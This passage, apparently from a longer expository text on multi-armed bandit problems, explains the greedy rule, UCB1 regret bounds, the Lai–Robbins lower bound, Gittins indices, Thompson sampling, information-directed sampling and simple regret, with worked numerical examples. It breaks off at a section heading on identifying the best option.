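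The greedy rule, which always takes the option with the higher average so far, can underestimate an option forever. Suppose option A succeeds 50% of the time and option B 80%, and the chooser tries each once before following the rule. There is a 10% chance that A's first trial succeeds and B's fails. B's average is then 0 and A's stays above 0, so the chooser never returns to B. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes this as the typical failure of the greedy rule with success-or-failure payoffs. When it happens, the chooser loses an expected 0.3 successes per round. Averaged over all runs, the loss is 0.03 per round, so cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

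Starting with more data only slowly reduces the risk of never choosing the better option. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who read all earlier reviews, buy one of two products and leave a review of their own. Each product starts with $N_0$ reviews, and each customer buys the one with the higher average. If the two products are close in quality, the probability that no customer ever buys the better one is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. A hundred times as many initial reviews therefore lowers this bound only tenfold. The same bound applies to cautious customers, who rank products by a plausible worst value, however cautious they are.

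The greedy rule does better when there are many nearly optimal options, because a chooser who wrongly abandons one good option soon finds another.

### From forced trials to UCB1

Robbins proposed a simple fix for the two-option case in 1952. The chooser draws up two sparse lists of rounds in advance, takes the first option in every round on one list and the second in every round on the other, and otherwise takes the option with the higher average payoff so far. Neither estimate can then stay wrong forever, and the forced trials become rare enough that the average payoff approaches that of the better option. But the best spacing of the forced trials depends on the unknown payoffs.

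Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, let the data determine the spacing. The leader is the option with the highest estimated average among those that already have a reasonable share of the trials. The options take turns as challenger, and the chooser tries a challenger only if its upper confidence bound, a value that its true average is unlikely to exceed, is at least the leader's estimated average. For normal payoffs with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound for an option tried $i$ times in $n$ rounds is roughly its sample average plus $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n/i}$.

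Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, then showed that a class of simple rules built on such bounds is optimal in the long run, whether one averages performance over a prior or looks at each possible set of payoffs separately. These results described what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a guarantee that holds after any number of rounds, for any payoffs between 0 and 1. Their simplest rule, UCB1, has become the standard example of optimism. The chooser tries every option once, and from then on takes the option with the highest value of

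$$\bar x_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar x_j$ is option $j$'s average payoff so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the chooser has tried it, and $t$ is the number of rounds played. The second term is the exploration bonus. It shrinks when the chooser tries the option and grows slowly while the option waits.

The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of $n_j$ payoffs falls short of the true mean by $a$ or more is at most $e^{-2n_ja^2}$. Setting $a$ equal to the bonus makes this upper limit $t^{-4}$, which is one in 10,000 after ten rounds.

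In this example, UCB1 chooses between options A and B. A succeeds in round 1 and B fails in round 2, after which the greedy rule would never try B again.

| Round | A's record | A's index | B's record | B's index | Choice and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 1 | 2.18 | 0 of 1 | 1.18 | A succeeds |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 2.05 | 0 of 1 | 1.48 | A succeeds |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 1.96 | 0 of 1 | 1.67 | A fails |
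| 6 | 3 of 4 | 1.65 | 0 of 1 | 1.79 | B succeeds |
| 7 | 3 of 4 | 1.70 | 1 of 2 | 1.84 | B succeeds |
| 8 | 3 of 4 | 1.74 | 2 of 3 | 1.81 | B |

In round 6, for example, A's index is $0.75 + \sqrt{2\ln 5/4} = 1.65$ and B's is $0 + \sqrt{2\ln 5/1} = 1.79$. All the indices are above 1, the highest possible payoff, so the bounds don't yet narrow down the true averages, but they still rank the options usefully. B's index rises from 1.18 to 1.79 without any new result for B, because $\ln t$ keeps growing, while A's index falls as its record lengthens and then includes a failure. B's unlucky start would have made the greedy chooser lose 0.3 in every later round, but the UCB1 chooser tries B again after three rounds with A.

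A chooser who follows UCB1 never permanently abandons an option, because $\ln t$ grows without limit. Someone following the Gittins index may do so, as the example with the guaranteed 0.6 showed, because discounting makes a very late discovery nearly worthless.

### Why a worse option gets few trials

A worse option costs little if the chooser tries it rarely. Write $\Delta$ for the gap between its true average and the best option's. Whenever the chooser takes the worse option, its index must be at least as high as the best option's. Auer and colleagues observe that this requires at least one of the following:

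- The best option's sample average is below its true average by at least its bonus.
- The worse option's sample average is above its true average by at least its bonus.
- The worse option's bonus is more than half of $\Delta$.

To see why, suppose none of them holds. The worse option's index is then less than its true average plus twice its bonus. That sum is at most the best option's true average, which is below the best option's index. So the chooser would have taken the best option.

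The first two cases are bad luck. For given numbers of trials, each has a probability of at most $t^{-4}$. Adding these probabilities over all possible numbers of trials and all rounds gives at most $\pi^2/3$, so bad luck accounts for fewer than four choices of the worse option on average, however long the process runs. The third case ends once the chooser has tried the option $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ times, because its bonus has then shrunk to half the gap. In $n$ rounds, the expected number of times the chooser takes the worse option is therefore at most

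$$\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Each of these choices loses $\Delta$ on average. Multiplying by $\Delta$ and adding up over the worse options gives the regret bound for UCB1:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \;\le\; 8\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} + \Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

For A and B, with a gap of 0.3, the bound on the loss is about 185 after a thousand rounds and 370 after a million. Always choosing A would lose 300 and 300,000, respectively. The bound is weak for short runs, though. With a gap of 0.1, it is useless for about the first 7,000 rounds because it exceeds the loss from always choosing the worse option.

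The bound also goes to infinity as the gap goes to zero, but the regret itself does not. A tiny gap makes the better option hard to identify, but each mistake then loses little reward. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi combine these two facts to show that the regret of rules like UCB1 with $K$ options is at most of order $\sqrt{nK\ln n}$, whatever the gaps. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero as $n$ grows, even in the worst case.

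These bounds apply to expected regret, and individual runs can go much worse. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that rules of this kind still have some probability of losing an amount proportional to $n$. That probability shrinks only as a power of $n$, and making it shrink exponentially is basically impossible for rules that do not rely on knowing the number of rounds in advance.

Very little of the argument depends on the details of UCB1. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reduces the proofs for several optimistic rules to one condition, that with high probability every estimate stays within its stated margin of error throughout. The rest of the proof needs no further probability theory. If the condition holds, each worse option is tried only until its margin of error is small compared with its gap from the best option.

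The condition also explains why the bonus contains a logarithm. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, suppose customers add a bonus of $\sqrt{\eta/n_j}$, where $\eta$ doesn't depend on the number of customers. The probability that nearly everyone ends up buying the worse product falls exponentially as $\eta$ rises, but it never reaches zero, so total losses still grow in proportion to the number of customers. Total losses grow only logarithmically if $\eta$ itself grows with the logarithm of that number. Optimism still works if only a fraction $q$ of customers are optimistic, because their purchases inform everyone else, but the loss from exploration rises by a factor of about $1/q$.

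### No rule can do much better

Lai and Robbins also proved that regret must grow at least logarithmically. Their theorem covers every rule whose regret, on every possible set of payoffs, eventually grows more slowly than any power of $n$. This condition excludes rules such as "always choose B", which have no regret when B happens to be best and are terrible otherwise. Take success-or-failure payoffs, and let a worse option have true average $\mu$ and the best option $\mu^*$. When $n$ is large, the chooser must on average try the worse option at least about

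$$\frac{\ln n}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu^*)}$$

times, where

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac pq + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

measures how quickly data from an option with average $p$ rule out the hypothesis that its average is $q$. Each of these trials loses the gap $\Delta$, so the regret from every worse option grows at least in proportion to $\ln n$.

The proof compares the real world, where B is better than A, with an alternative world that differs only in that A is slightly better than B. Only trials of A can distinguish the two worlds, and $m$ trials typically make the observed results about $e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}}$ times as likely in the real world as in the alternative one. If the chooser tries A noticeably fewer than $\ln n/\mathrm{kl}$ times, this ratio is smaller than $n$. The same results, with the chooser almost always taking B, would then occur in the alternative world with a probability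 noticeably above $1/n$. Regret in that case would be proportional to $n$, so the expected regret in the alternative world would grow as a power of $n$, which would violate the theorem's condition. A rule that performs well in every world must therefore keep trying the option that looks worse.

For A and B, $\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.8)$ is 0.223, so in the long run any such rule must try A at least about $4.5\ln n$ times, or 62 times in a million rounds. The upper bound for UCB1 is about 1,230 times. This bound also grows logarithmically, but its constant is about twenty times too large, partly because UCB1 allows for the noisiest payoffs possible between 0 and 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a refinement, KL-UCB, that builds its confidence bounds from $\mathrm{kl}$ and reaches the optimal constant for success-or-failure payoffs.

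Optimism is one of several ways to achieve logarithmic regret. Another method, ε-greedy, takes the option with the highest average except in a fraction ε of rounds, when it picks at random. With a constant ε, the random choices never become rarer, so regret grows linearly. Auer and colleagues proved that regret becomes logarithmic if ε falls in proportion to $1/t$, but setting the rate requires knowing a lower bound on the gap between the best option and the second best.

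Auer and colleagues also compared the methods on seven problems with two or ten options, over 100,000 rounds. A well-tuned version of ε-greedy almost always did best, but with poor tuning its performance usually deteriorated quickly. It also did worse when there were many inferior options of differing quality, because random exploration tries the worst options as often as the promising ones. A version of UCB1 that estimates each option's variance performed about as well as the tuned ε-greedy in most cases without needing tuning, although Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it. The practical argument for optimism is that it directs trials to the options that might still be best, without requiring anyone to know the gaps between the options' average rewards.

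### The Gittins index of a patient chooser

UCB1 uses no prior and no discount factor, while the Gittins index uses both. The two nevertheless nearly coincide for a chooser who is patient enough. Russo considers an option with normally distributed payoffs whose true average has a normal posterior, with mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. As the discount factor $\beta$ approaches 1, the Gittins index satisfies

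$$G = \hat\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\beta)\,\hat\sigma + o(1),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$ is the $\beta$-quantile of the standard normal distribution and $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes in the limit. In other words, the index approaches a value that the option's true average exceeds with probability $1-\beta$. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an expected 100 rounds, and the matching quantile is the value that the option has a one in 100 chance of exceeding.

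The proof bounds the index from above and below by treating it as the highest fee per round that the chooser would pay to play. It is enough to consider a posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

For the upper bound, imagine a chooser who learns the option's true average $\theta$ exactly after one trial. Better information can't hurt, so this chooser would accept at least as high a fee as someone who sees only noisy payoffs. At a fee of $\lambda$, the first round loses $\lambda$ on average, and afterwards the chooser stays only if $\theta > \lambda$. The fee at which this breaks even solves

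$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\theta-\lambda,\,0)\big].$$

The expectation on the right shrinks roughly like $e^{-\lambda^2/2}$, so for a patient chooser $\lambda$ is close to $\sqrt{2\ln(1/(1-\beta))}$.

The lower bound comes from a crude plan that uses only noisy payoffs. The chooser tries the option for a fixed number of rounds, then stays forever if the posterior mean is above the fee and leaves otherwise. The best plan is at least as good as this one, so the index is at least the fee at which the crude plan breaks even. Russo lets the length of the test grow like the square of $\ln(1/(1-\beta))$. That is long enough to learn $\theta$ almost exactly but very short compared with the expected $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds, so losses during the test hardly matter. The crude plan's break-even fee approaches the same $\sqrt{2\ln(1/(1-\beta))}$, and so does the normal quantile.

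Convergence is slow. At $\beta = 0.99$, when the chooser expects 100 rounds, the quantile is 2.33, but solving the equation for the fully informed chooser gives a fee of only 1.72. The true index can't be higher than that, so the formula overstates the bonus by at least a third.

Outcome noise widens the difference between the quantile formula and the Gittins index. The quantile formula depends on how uncertain the chooser is about the option, but not on how noisy its payoffs are. The Gittins index accounts for both the noise and the horizon. Russo warns that upper confidence bound rules can explore wastefully when the noise is large relative to the horizon.

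With a fixed number of rounds, the Gittins bonus disappears by the end, as in the four-round example, while an option's UCB index keeps rising while it isn't chosen. Even so, Lattimore proved that for normally distributed payoffs, the fixed-horizon Gittins rule with a flat prior has a logarithmic regret bound of the same form as UCB's.

### Optimism in the ranking

A person can follow any of these rules without believing that an unfamiliar option is better than the evidence suggests. For options A and B of the opening section, whose posterior means were 0.80 and 0.46, the quantile formula at $\beta = 0.99$ gives scores of 1.84 and 2.40. Someone who ranks the options this way tries B next, but still expects an average reward of 0.46 from it. They should refuse to commit to B permanently for a fee of 2 per round, since they would lose 1.54 per round on average, whereas someone who believed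 that B was worth 2.40 would accept.

An upper confidence bound is the highest value that the evidence has not yet ruled out, and an option's true value is nearly always at or below a well-calibrated bound. The chosen option usually yields less than its bound, but this doesn't make the bound wrong, because it isn't a forecast of the reward. Using it as a forecast, for example in a budget, would be a mistake.

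Shrinkage and optimism are therefore compatible, and Bayes-UCB, a rule studied in Kaufmann's *On Bayesian Index Policies for Sequential Resource Allocation* (2018), combines them. It computes each option's posterior distribution, with whatever shrinkage the prior implies, and then ranks the options by a high quantile of that distribution. In round $t$, the posterior probability above this quantile is slightly less than $1/t$. Kaufmann proved that a slight variant reaches the Lai–Robbins lower bound for a broad class of payoff distributions and for any prior that gives positive density to every possible average. The prior affects how soon the chooser tries an unfamiliar option, but its influence on the rate of regret disappears with enough rounds.

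### Thompson sampling

Thompson's method of 1933, the oldest for bandit problems, explores without adding a bonus. In each round the chooser draws one value at random from each option's posterior distribution and takes the option with the highest draw, so the chance of choosing an option equals the probability that it is the best. Since B has a 36% chance of being better than A, the chooser would have a 36% chance of trying B in the first round. That chance would rise or fall as results came in.

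Thompson sampling is not optimistic in any single round, because a random draw is as likely to fall below the middle of the posterior as above it. It still protects against lasting underestimates, because an option with an uncertain value sometimes gets a very high draw and is tried again. These rare high draws are necessary, since Banihashem and colleagues show that the permanent failures return if the draws have to stay within a confidence interval of fixed $\eta$.

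Without that restriction, Thompson sampling's regret grows logarithmically, as UCB1's does, and it reaches the Lai–Robbins bound for some choices of prior. In Kaufmann's experiments, it performed about as well as Bayes-UCB, with each sometimes slightly ahead.

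## When does uncertainty add nothing to an option's value?

The information from a trial is valuable only if it could change a later choice and the chooser wouldn't soon learn it anyway. Bayes-UCB and Thompson sampling use uncertainty as a proxy for this, and try an option more often when the chooser is less certain of its value.

### Noisy payoffs and changing values

Piray separates two sources of uncertainty about an option, outcome noise and drift. Drift means that the option's true value changes over time, as when a restaurant keeps replacing its cooks. Both leave the chooser less sure of the option's current value, but Piray proved that, for a given posterior standard deviation, more outcome noise never raises the exploration bonus and faster drift never lowers it.

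In the model, an option's true value changes by a random amount with standard deviation $\delta$ each round, and each payoff is the true value plus normal noise with standard deviation $\omega$. Piray's index is Gittins's guaranteed payoff, recast as the lowest salary for which the chooser would give up the option for good. Adding a constant to every payoff raises this salary by the same constant, so the bonus doesn't depend on the posterior mean.

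The bonus depends on how far a trial can move the posterior mean. If the posterior standard deviation is $\hat\sigma$, the standard deviation of that movement is

$$\frac{\hat\sigma^2+\delta^2}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+\delta^2+\omega^2}},$$

which rises with drift and falls with outcome noise.

The proof for outcome noise compares two people who face the same option, one of whom sees noisier payoffs. We can construct the noisier payoffs by adding random numbers to the cleaner ones. The person with cleaner payoffs could generate such numbers too, and so could copy any plan the other person might follow for when to retire. Because the added noise averages zero, the copied plan earns the same on average, so the person with cleaner payoffs does at least as well and needs at least as high a salary to retire.

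The proof for drift relies on the fact that a chooser who can abandon an option benefits from a wider spread in what a trial might reveal about its value. Drift widens that spread for the next trial and renews the uncertainty afterwards, so later trials remain informative.

Piray tested several rules in simulations with four options, 200 rounds and a discount factor of 0.95. In one set, all four options drifted equally, but the noise in their payoffs had a standard deviation of 3 for two options and 30 for the other two. In another set, all four were equally noisy, but two drifted by about 1 per round and two by about 10. The table gives the average discounted regret over 1,000 runs. The UCB rule here adds two posterior standard deviations to the mean, and CAUSE is a formula Piray derived that accounts for both noise and drift.

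| Rule | Options differ in noise | Options differ in drift |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| UCB | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| Gittins index | 74.1 | 125.0 |
| CAUSE | 74.0 | 103.3 |

When the options differed in noise, UCB and Thompson sampling did worse than the greedy rule, which never explores on purpose, because they spent trials on options whose payoffs revealed very little. When the options differed in drift, the greedy rule was by far the worst. A smaller UCB bonus helped in both cases. With a bonus of one standard deviation instead of two, UCB matched CAUSE on the drifting options, but none of the four bonus sizes Piray tried matched it on the noisy ones. The noise levels in that test differed by a factor of ten. In a milder test, with noise of 3 or 5 and drift of 1 or 2, UCB with a bonus of one standard deviation was statistically tied with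 CAUSE.

The result about noise is also limited, because it compares options with equal posterior standard deviations. It applies directly to two untried options with the same prior. Once the chooser has tried both equally often, the noisier one has the larger posterior standard deviation, because the chooser learned less from each trial, and this raises its bonus. Piray acknowledges that this indirect effect dominated in the simulations. It still matters whether the chooser recognises noise. A simulated agent that mistook outcome noise for drift explored the noisy options 2.6 times as often as one that could distinguish noise from drift.

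### The same noise can count twice

Outcome noise also affects the choice between options A and B from the opening section. B's estimate of 1.5, with estimate noise of 1.5, could be a rough forecast for an option whose payoffs vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It could also be the average of four payoffs with a standard deviation of 3, since $3/\sqrt4 = 1.5$. Shrinkage adjusts the estimate by the same amount in both cases, but another trial is worth much more in the first, because a single payoff there is a more precise measure of B's average.

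| Source of B's estimate | Outcome noise | Value of one trial, per later choice | Later choices needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough forecast | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Average of four payoffs | 3 | 0.006 | 55 |

Planning four trials in a row reduces the 55 to about 30, because four results together are more likely to change the choice. That is still ten times as many as with the rough forecast.

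An option's record can be unreliable because its payoffs are noisy. That noise makes the option more likely to be overrated, and it also makes a new trial less informative. The argument for trying an option to learn about it is therefore weakest where the optimizer's curse is strong. The argument is much stronger when an option is unfamiliar only because nobody has looked at it closely.

### Information that cannot change the choice

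Some uncertainty has no bearing on what to do. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, imagine a website that can show a customer any selection of its products, from which the customer picks a favourite. The customer's preferences are unknown, but showing every product is always best, so there is nothing to gain from learning them. A rule that rewarded all information equally might still hide the customer's favourite product to find out which one comes second.

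A single trial can also seem irrelevant when a series of trials would not be. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a familiar option succeeds half the time, and an unfamiliar one succeeds either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If the chooser gives the better possibility a probability of 20%, the unfamiliar option's expected success rate is 0.35. One success raises it to 0.46, which is still below 0.5, so no single result could change the choice. Two successes in a row would raise it to 0.60. A rule called the knowledge gradient, which counts only the immediate improvement from the next observation, would never try this option, however many rounds remained, so its average loss would stay at 0.05 per round.

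### A bad option that reveals a better one

So far, each trial has given information only about the option tried. In a linear bandit, a trial of one option also gives information about others, because each option's average payoff is a weighted sum of its known features, and the unknown weights are the same for every option. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) uses a small linear bandit to show that optimism can fail badly.

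To make the example concrete, imagine a drinks company that sells one of three recipes each day. Customers value a drink according to how much base and additive it contains. A unit of base is worth 1 and a unit of additive is worth nothing, but the company doesn't know this.

| Recipe | Base | Additive | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blend | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Additive only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

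The company soon learns what the base is worth, because it sells the plain drink most of the time. The blend would be better than the plain drink if the additive were worth more than 0.5 per unit. The company could test this by selling the blend, but the blend contains so little additive that its payoff barely depends on the additive's value. If payoffs have a noise standard deviation of 1, this test takes about $20{,}000\ln n$ trials over a long run of $n$ days. Each trial loses 0.01, for a total loss of about $200\ln n$. Selling the additive alone loses 1 per trial but takes only about $8\ln n$ trials, for a total loss of about $8\ln n$.

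An optimistic rule instead stops selling the additive alone as soon as that recipe's upper confidence bound falls below 1, the value of the plain drink. With the tightest standard bounds, this happens after about $2\ln n$ trials. Those trials are enough to show that the additive alone is not the best recipe, but not that the additive is worth less than 0.5. The company has to get the rest of the evidence from the blend, which brings the total loss to at least $152\ln n$, or 19 times the minimum.

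Wider confidence bounds would keep the additive in use for longer. But Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that, for any fixed width, some version of the example makes the optimistic rule worse than the best rule by an arbitrarily large factor. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason, since it rarely tries an option that is very unlikely, given the data so far, to be the best.

This failure concerns very long runs on particular problems, and Lattimore and Szepesvári accept that optimistic rules come close to the best possible worst-case guarantee. Still, in simulations reported in *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024), linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling had much higher regret on this example than rules that weigh an option's expected loss against the information it provides.

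### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's remedy is to measure directly how much each option would reveal about which option is best. Their rule, information-directed sampling, chooses the option, or the random mixture of options, with the lowest value of

$$\frac{(\text{expected loss this round})^2}{\text{information gained about which option is best}}.$$

The expected loss is how far an option is expected to fall short of the best one, whichever that turns out to be. The information gain is the expected reduction in entropy, which measures how spread out the chooser's probabilities are over which option is best. One bit of information halves a list of equally likely candidates.

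Suppose one of 100 options pays 1 every time and the rest pay nothing, with each equally likely to be the good one. Another option, option 0, pays $1/(2k)$ if the good option is number $k$. Its payoff is never more than 0.5, so it can't be the best option, but it reveals which one is. UCB and Thompson sampling never try option 0. They go through the others one at a time and on average miss out on a total payoff of about 50 before they find the good one.

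Trying one of the 100 ordinary options has an expected loss of 0.99 and yields only 0.08 bits of information on average, so its ratio is about 12. Option 0 has almost the same expected loss, 0.97, but yields 6.6 bits, so its ratio is 0.14. Information-directed sampling therefore tries option 0 once and takes the good option from then on.

The rule also handles the website example correctly. The best display is already known, so experiments yield no information about it, and showing everything has an expected loss of zero. In the example with the two possible success rates, the rule always gives the unfamiliar option some chance of a trial, because even a result too weak to change the choice shifts the probabilities.

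In *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020), Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues adapted the rule to linear bandits and proved that their version achieves the lowest possible long-run regret, which optimistic rules do not. Its worst-case guarantee is also nearly optimal. In their experiments, it was competitive with UCB in shorter runs and could be much better in long ones.

The main drawback of information-directed sampling is that the information gain can be hard to calculate when there are many options. How "information" is defined also matters. In Piray's simulation with noisy options, information-directed sampling had a regret of 87.5, no better than the greedy rule. But Piray's version measured information about each option's own value rather than about which option is best, so the simulation is an imperfect test of Russo and Van Roy's idea.

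### When ordinary choices supply the information

Even useful information adds nothing to an option's value if the chooser will get it without exploring on purpose. The greedy rule can then match or outperform rules that explore.

Uncertainty can add nothing to an option's value when there are many good options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which the number of options is at least the square root of the number of rounds. The chooser tries each option once and then follows the greedy rule, always picking the option with the highest average so far. This works well as long as the average of at least one good option never falls too low. For example, an option that succeeds at least 90% of the time has at least a 20% chance that its running average never falls to 80%. With 30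 such options, the chance that all of them fall that low at some point is about one in a thousand.

Bayati and colleagues studied a greedy rule that first picks about $\sqrt T$ options at random and ignores the rest. For success-or-failure payoffs, they proved that its regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and no rule can do better than order $\sqrt T$. For normally distributed payoffs, they proved only a weaker bound of order $T^{2/3}$. Both results assume that nearly optimal options are reasonably common, meaning that the probability that a random option falls within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible value is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. In a simulation with 300 options and 8,000 rounds, the greedy rule on a random subset beat UCB and Thompson sampling. With only 8 options, the greedy rule did much worse.

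Varied circumstances can have a similar effect. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, consider a doctor choosing between two treatments for a stream of different patients. Each treatment's effect depends on the patient's characteristics, whose weights are unknown. If one treatment looks better for older patients and the other for younger ones, the doctor uses both while always choosing the one that looks better for the current patient. Bastani and colleagues proved that the regret of this greedy rule then grows only logarithmically, which is the best possible rate.

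Their proof requires that, whatever the doctor currently believes, the patients who seem suited to each treatment vary enough to reveal all of its weights. This excludes treatments with an unknown effect that is the same for everyone, which is a serious restriction because uncertainty about an unfamiliar option is often about its overall quality. The guarantee also covers only two options. Outside these conditions, the greedy rule succeeds with some probability and otherwise may keep making bad choices indefinitely. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose a rule called Greedy-First, which starts greedily and explores on purpose only if the data on some option are too uniform.

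The greedy rule often does well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others in which the greedy rule beat a wide range of bandit methods on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found a general condition for the greedy rule to succeed in problems with a fixed set of options and a finite list of possible payoff patterns. The rule succeeds in the long run, whatever data it starts with, if and only if learning the true average of any worse option would be enough to show that it isn't the best. For example, if the averages of two options are known to add up to 1, someone who learns that the first averages 0.4 knows that the second averages 0.6. If the options are unrelated, learning the first one's average shows nothing about the second, and the chooser may stay with the first forever.

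Slivkins and colleagues found that the condition fails for almost all linear bandits in which circumstances don't vary. But their result is about an unlimited number of rounds, and the probability of getting stuck may be very small, so the greedy rule could still do well when there are many options and few rounds.

### A test for an unfamiliar option

These results suggest four questions to ask before giving an unfamiliar option a bonus:

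1. What result, or series of results, would change a later choice? If there is none, the bonus is zero.
2. How many trials would it take to tell such a result from luck, and would enough choices remain afterwards to repay them?
3. Would the same information arrive anyway, through choices that already look best?
4. Could some other option reveal it at a lower total cost, even one that is known to be inferior?

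A commuter's usual route takes 30 minutes on average, and their best guess for a new route is 32 minutes, with a posterior standard deviation of 5. If travel times on the new route vary by about 5 minutes from day to day, one trial adds an expected 2 minutes and saves an average of 0.63 minutes on each later trip, so the commuter recovers the added time after four later trips. If travel times vary by 20 minutes, recovering it takes about 80 later trips. If a navigation app shows accurate times for both routes every morning, the commuter should give the new route no bonus, however uncertain they are about it.

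## How can search be optimistic and the final choice cautious?

The bonus for an unfamiliar option should be added to its posterior mean, the estimate after shrinkage has corrected for noise in past evidence. That correction is the same however many choices remain. The bonus reflects the value of future evidence, so it falls to zero by the last choice, which the chooser should make using the posterior means alone.

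### Correct the estimate first

Options A and B from the opening section had posterior standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.83. Their ranking depends on which score the chooser uses.

| Score | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.80 | 0.46 | A |
| 90th percentile | 1.37 | 1.53 | B |
| 10th percentile | 0.23 | −0.60 | A |

Here the 90th percentile is the upper confidence bound and the 10th is the lower one. B's percentiles exceed A's only above about the 81st, so a chooser whose short horizon justifies only a small bonus for uncertainty stays with A. A is also the better choice by posterior mean, with no penalty for uncertainty. Whether a final choice should ever include such a penalty is a separate question.

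Suppose the horizon is long enough to make a trial of B worthwhile, and B's payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5. B's posterior mean will rise above A's only if the trial's payoff is above about 0.92, which has a 32% chance of happening. A payoff of 0.70 would be better than expected, but it would raise B's posterior mean only to 0.64. If only one choice remained after that payoff, the chooser should take A.

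Adding the bonus to B's raw estimate of 1.5 would count B's uncertainty in its favour twice. That estimate is already at the 89th percentile of B's posterior, 1.04 above the mean, while A's raw estimate is only 0.20 above its posterior mean. Starting from the raw estimates therefore already gives B a much larger bonus than A, only because B's estimate was noisier. Adding the distance between B's posterior mean and its 90th percentile then brings B's score to 2.57, which B's true value has less than a 1% chance of exceeding. The mistake would remain in the last round, after the bonus is dropped, because the raw estimates would still favour B.

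UCB1 adds its bonus to the raw average. It uses no prior, which amounts to assuming that all true averages are equally plausible beforehand, and the raw average needs no correction under that assumption. Over many rounds, further trials reveal which options were overrated, even without a correction. A chooser with few rounds and a defensible prior can avoid many of those trials.

### When only the final choice counts

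Sometimes the search and the choice are separate tasks, as when a cosmetics company tests several creams and then sells one. Bubeck and colleagues came to this problem through computer Go. Before each move, a program such as MoGo uses a fixed amount of computing time to simulate games. Simulating a bad move takes no more time than simulating a good one, yet such programs used search rules designed to keep cumulative regret low.

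The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues limits how good the final choice can be after a search of that kind. Suppose a method guarantees that, for all options with success-or-failure payoffs, its expected cumulative regret over $n$ rounds is at most a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$. Take any three or more options with different success rates, all below 1. Then for at least one way of ordering them, the expected simple regret satisfies

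$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the second best, and $D$ doesn't depend on $n$. The condition about ordering is there because a method that always recommends the first option on the list is perfect when that option happens to be the best.

For UCB1, $\varepsilon(n)$ is $\ln n$, so the lower bound on simple regret falls only as a power of $1/n$. If cumulative regret grows in proportion to $n$, the bound falls exponentially. No method can make simple regret fall faster than exponentially, because cumulative regret never exceeds $n$.

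The proof relies on an unlucky case in which the best and the worst option have both failed in every trial so far, so their results don't show which is which. Recommending any third option is a mistake because it isn't the best. Recommending either of the two that failed is a mistake if that option is actually the worst.

A search with low cumulative regret soon stops trying an option that keeps failing, so a short run of bad luck is enough to make a good option look bad. An option that succeeds half the time has about a one in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row, but only about a $10^{-90}$ chance of failing 300 times in a row. If the search gives a failing option only about $\ln n$ of its $n$ trials, the probability of a misleading record falls only as a power of $1/n$, and no rule for the final choice can make up for the missing data.

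A low-regret search can still lead to a good final choice. If the searcher picks the final option at random, in proportion to how often they tried each one, the expected simple regret is exactly the expected cumulative regret divided by $n$. In the earlier example with success rates of 50% and 80%, UCB1's expected cumulative regret is at most 370 after a million rounds, so this method's expected simple regret is below 0.0004.

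Sampling every option equally also wastes trials when there are many options and a moderate budget. In simulations with 20 options, Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB searches led to better final choices because they soon concentrated on the best few. The simulations never reached the point where equal sampling does better. By then, simple regret is usually tiny, sometimes below the precision of a computer.

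The theory also suggests that a searcher should be more optimistic when only the final choice counts. Replacing UCB1's bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n_j}$ with $\sqrt{3\ln t/n_j}$ raises the main term of the bound on cumulative regret by half. But if the searcher finally picks the most-tried option, the bound on simple regret improves from order $n^{-2}$ to order $n^{-4}$ once $n$ is large enough. The extra trials of apparently inferior options don't count against the searcher here, and they make it less likely that the searcher has overlooked the best one.

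### Identifying the best option

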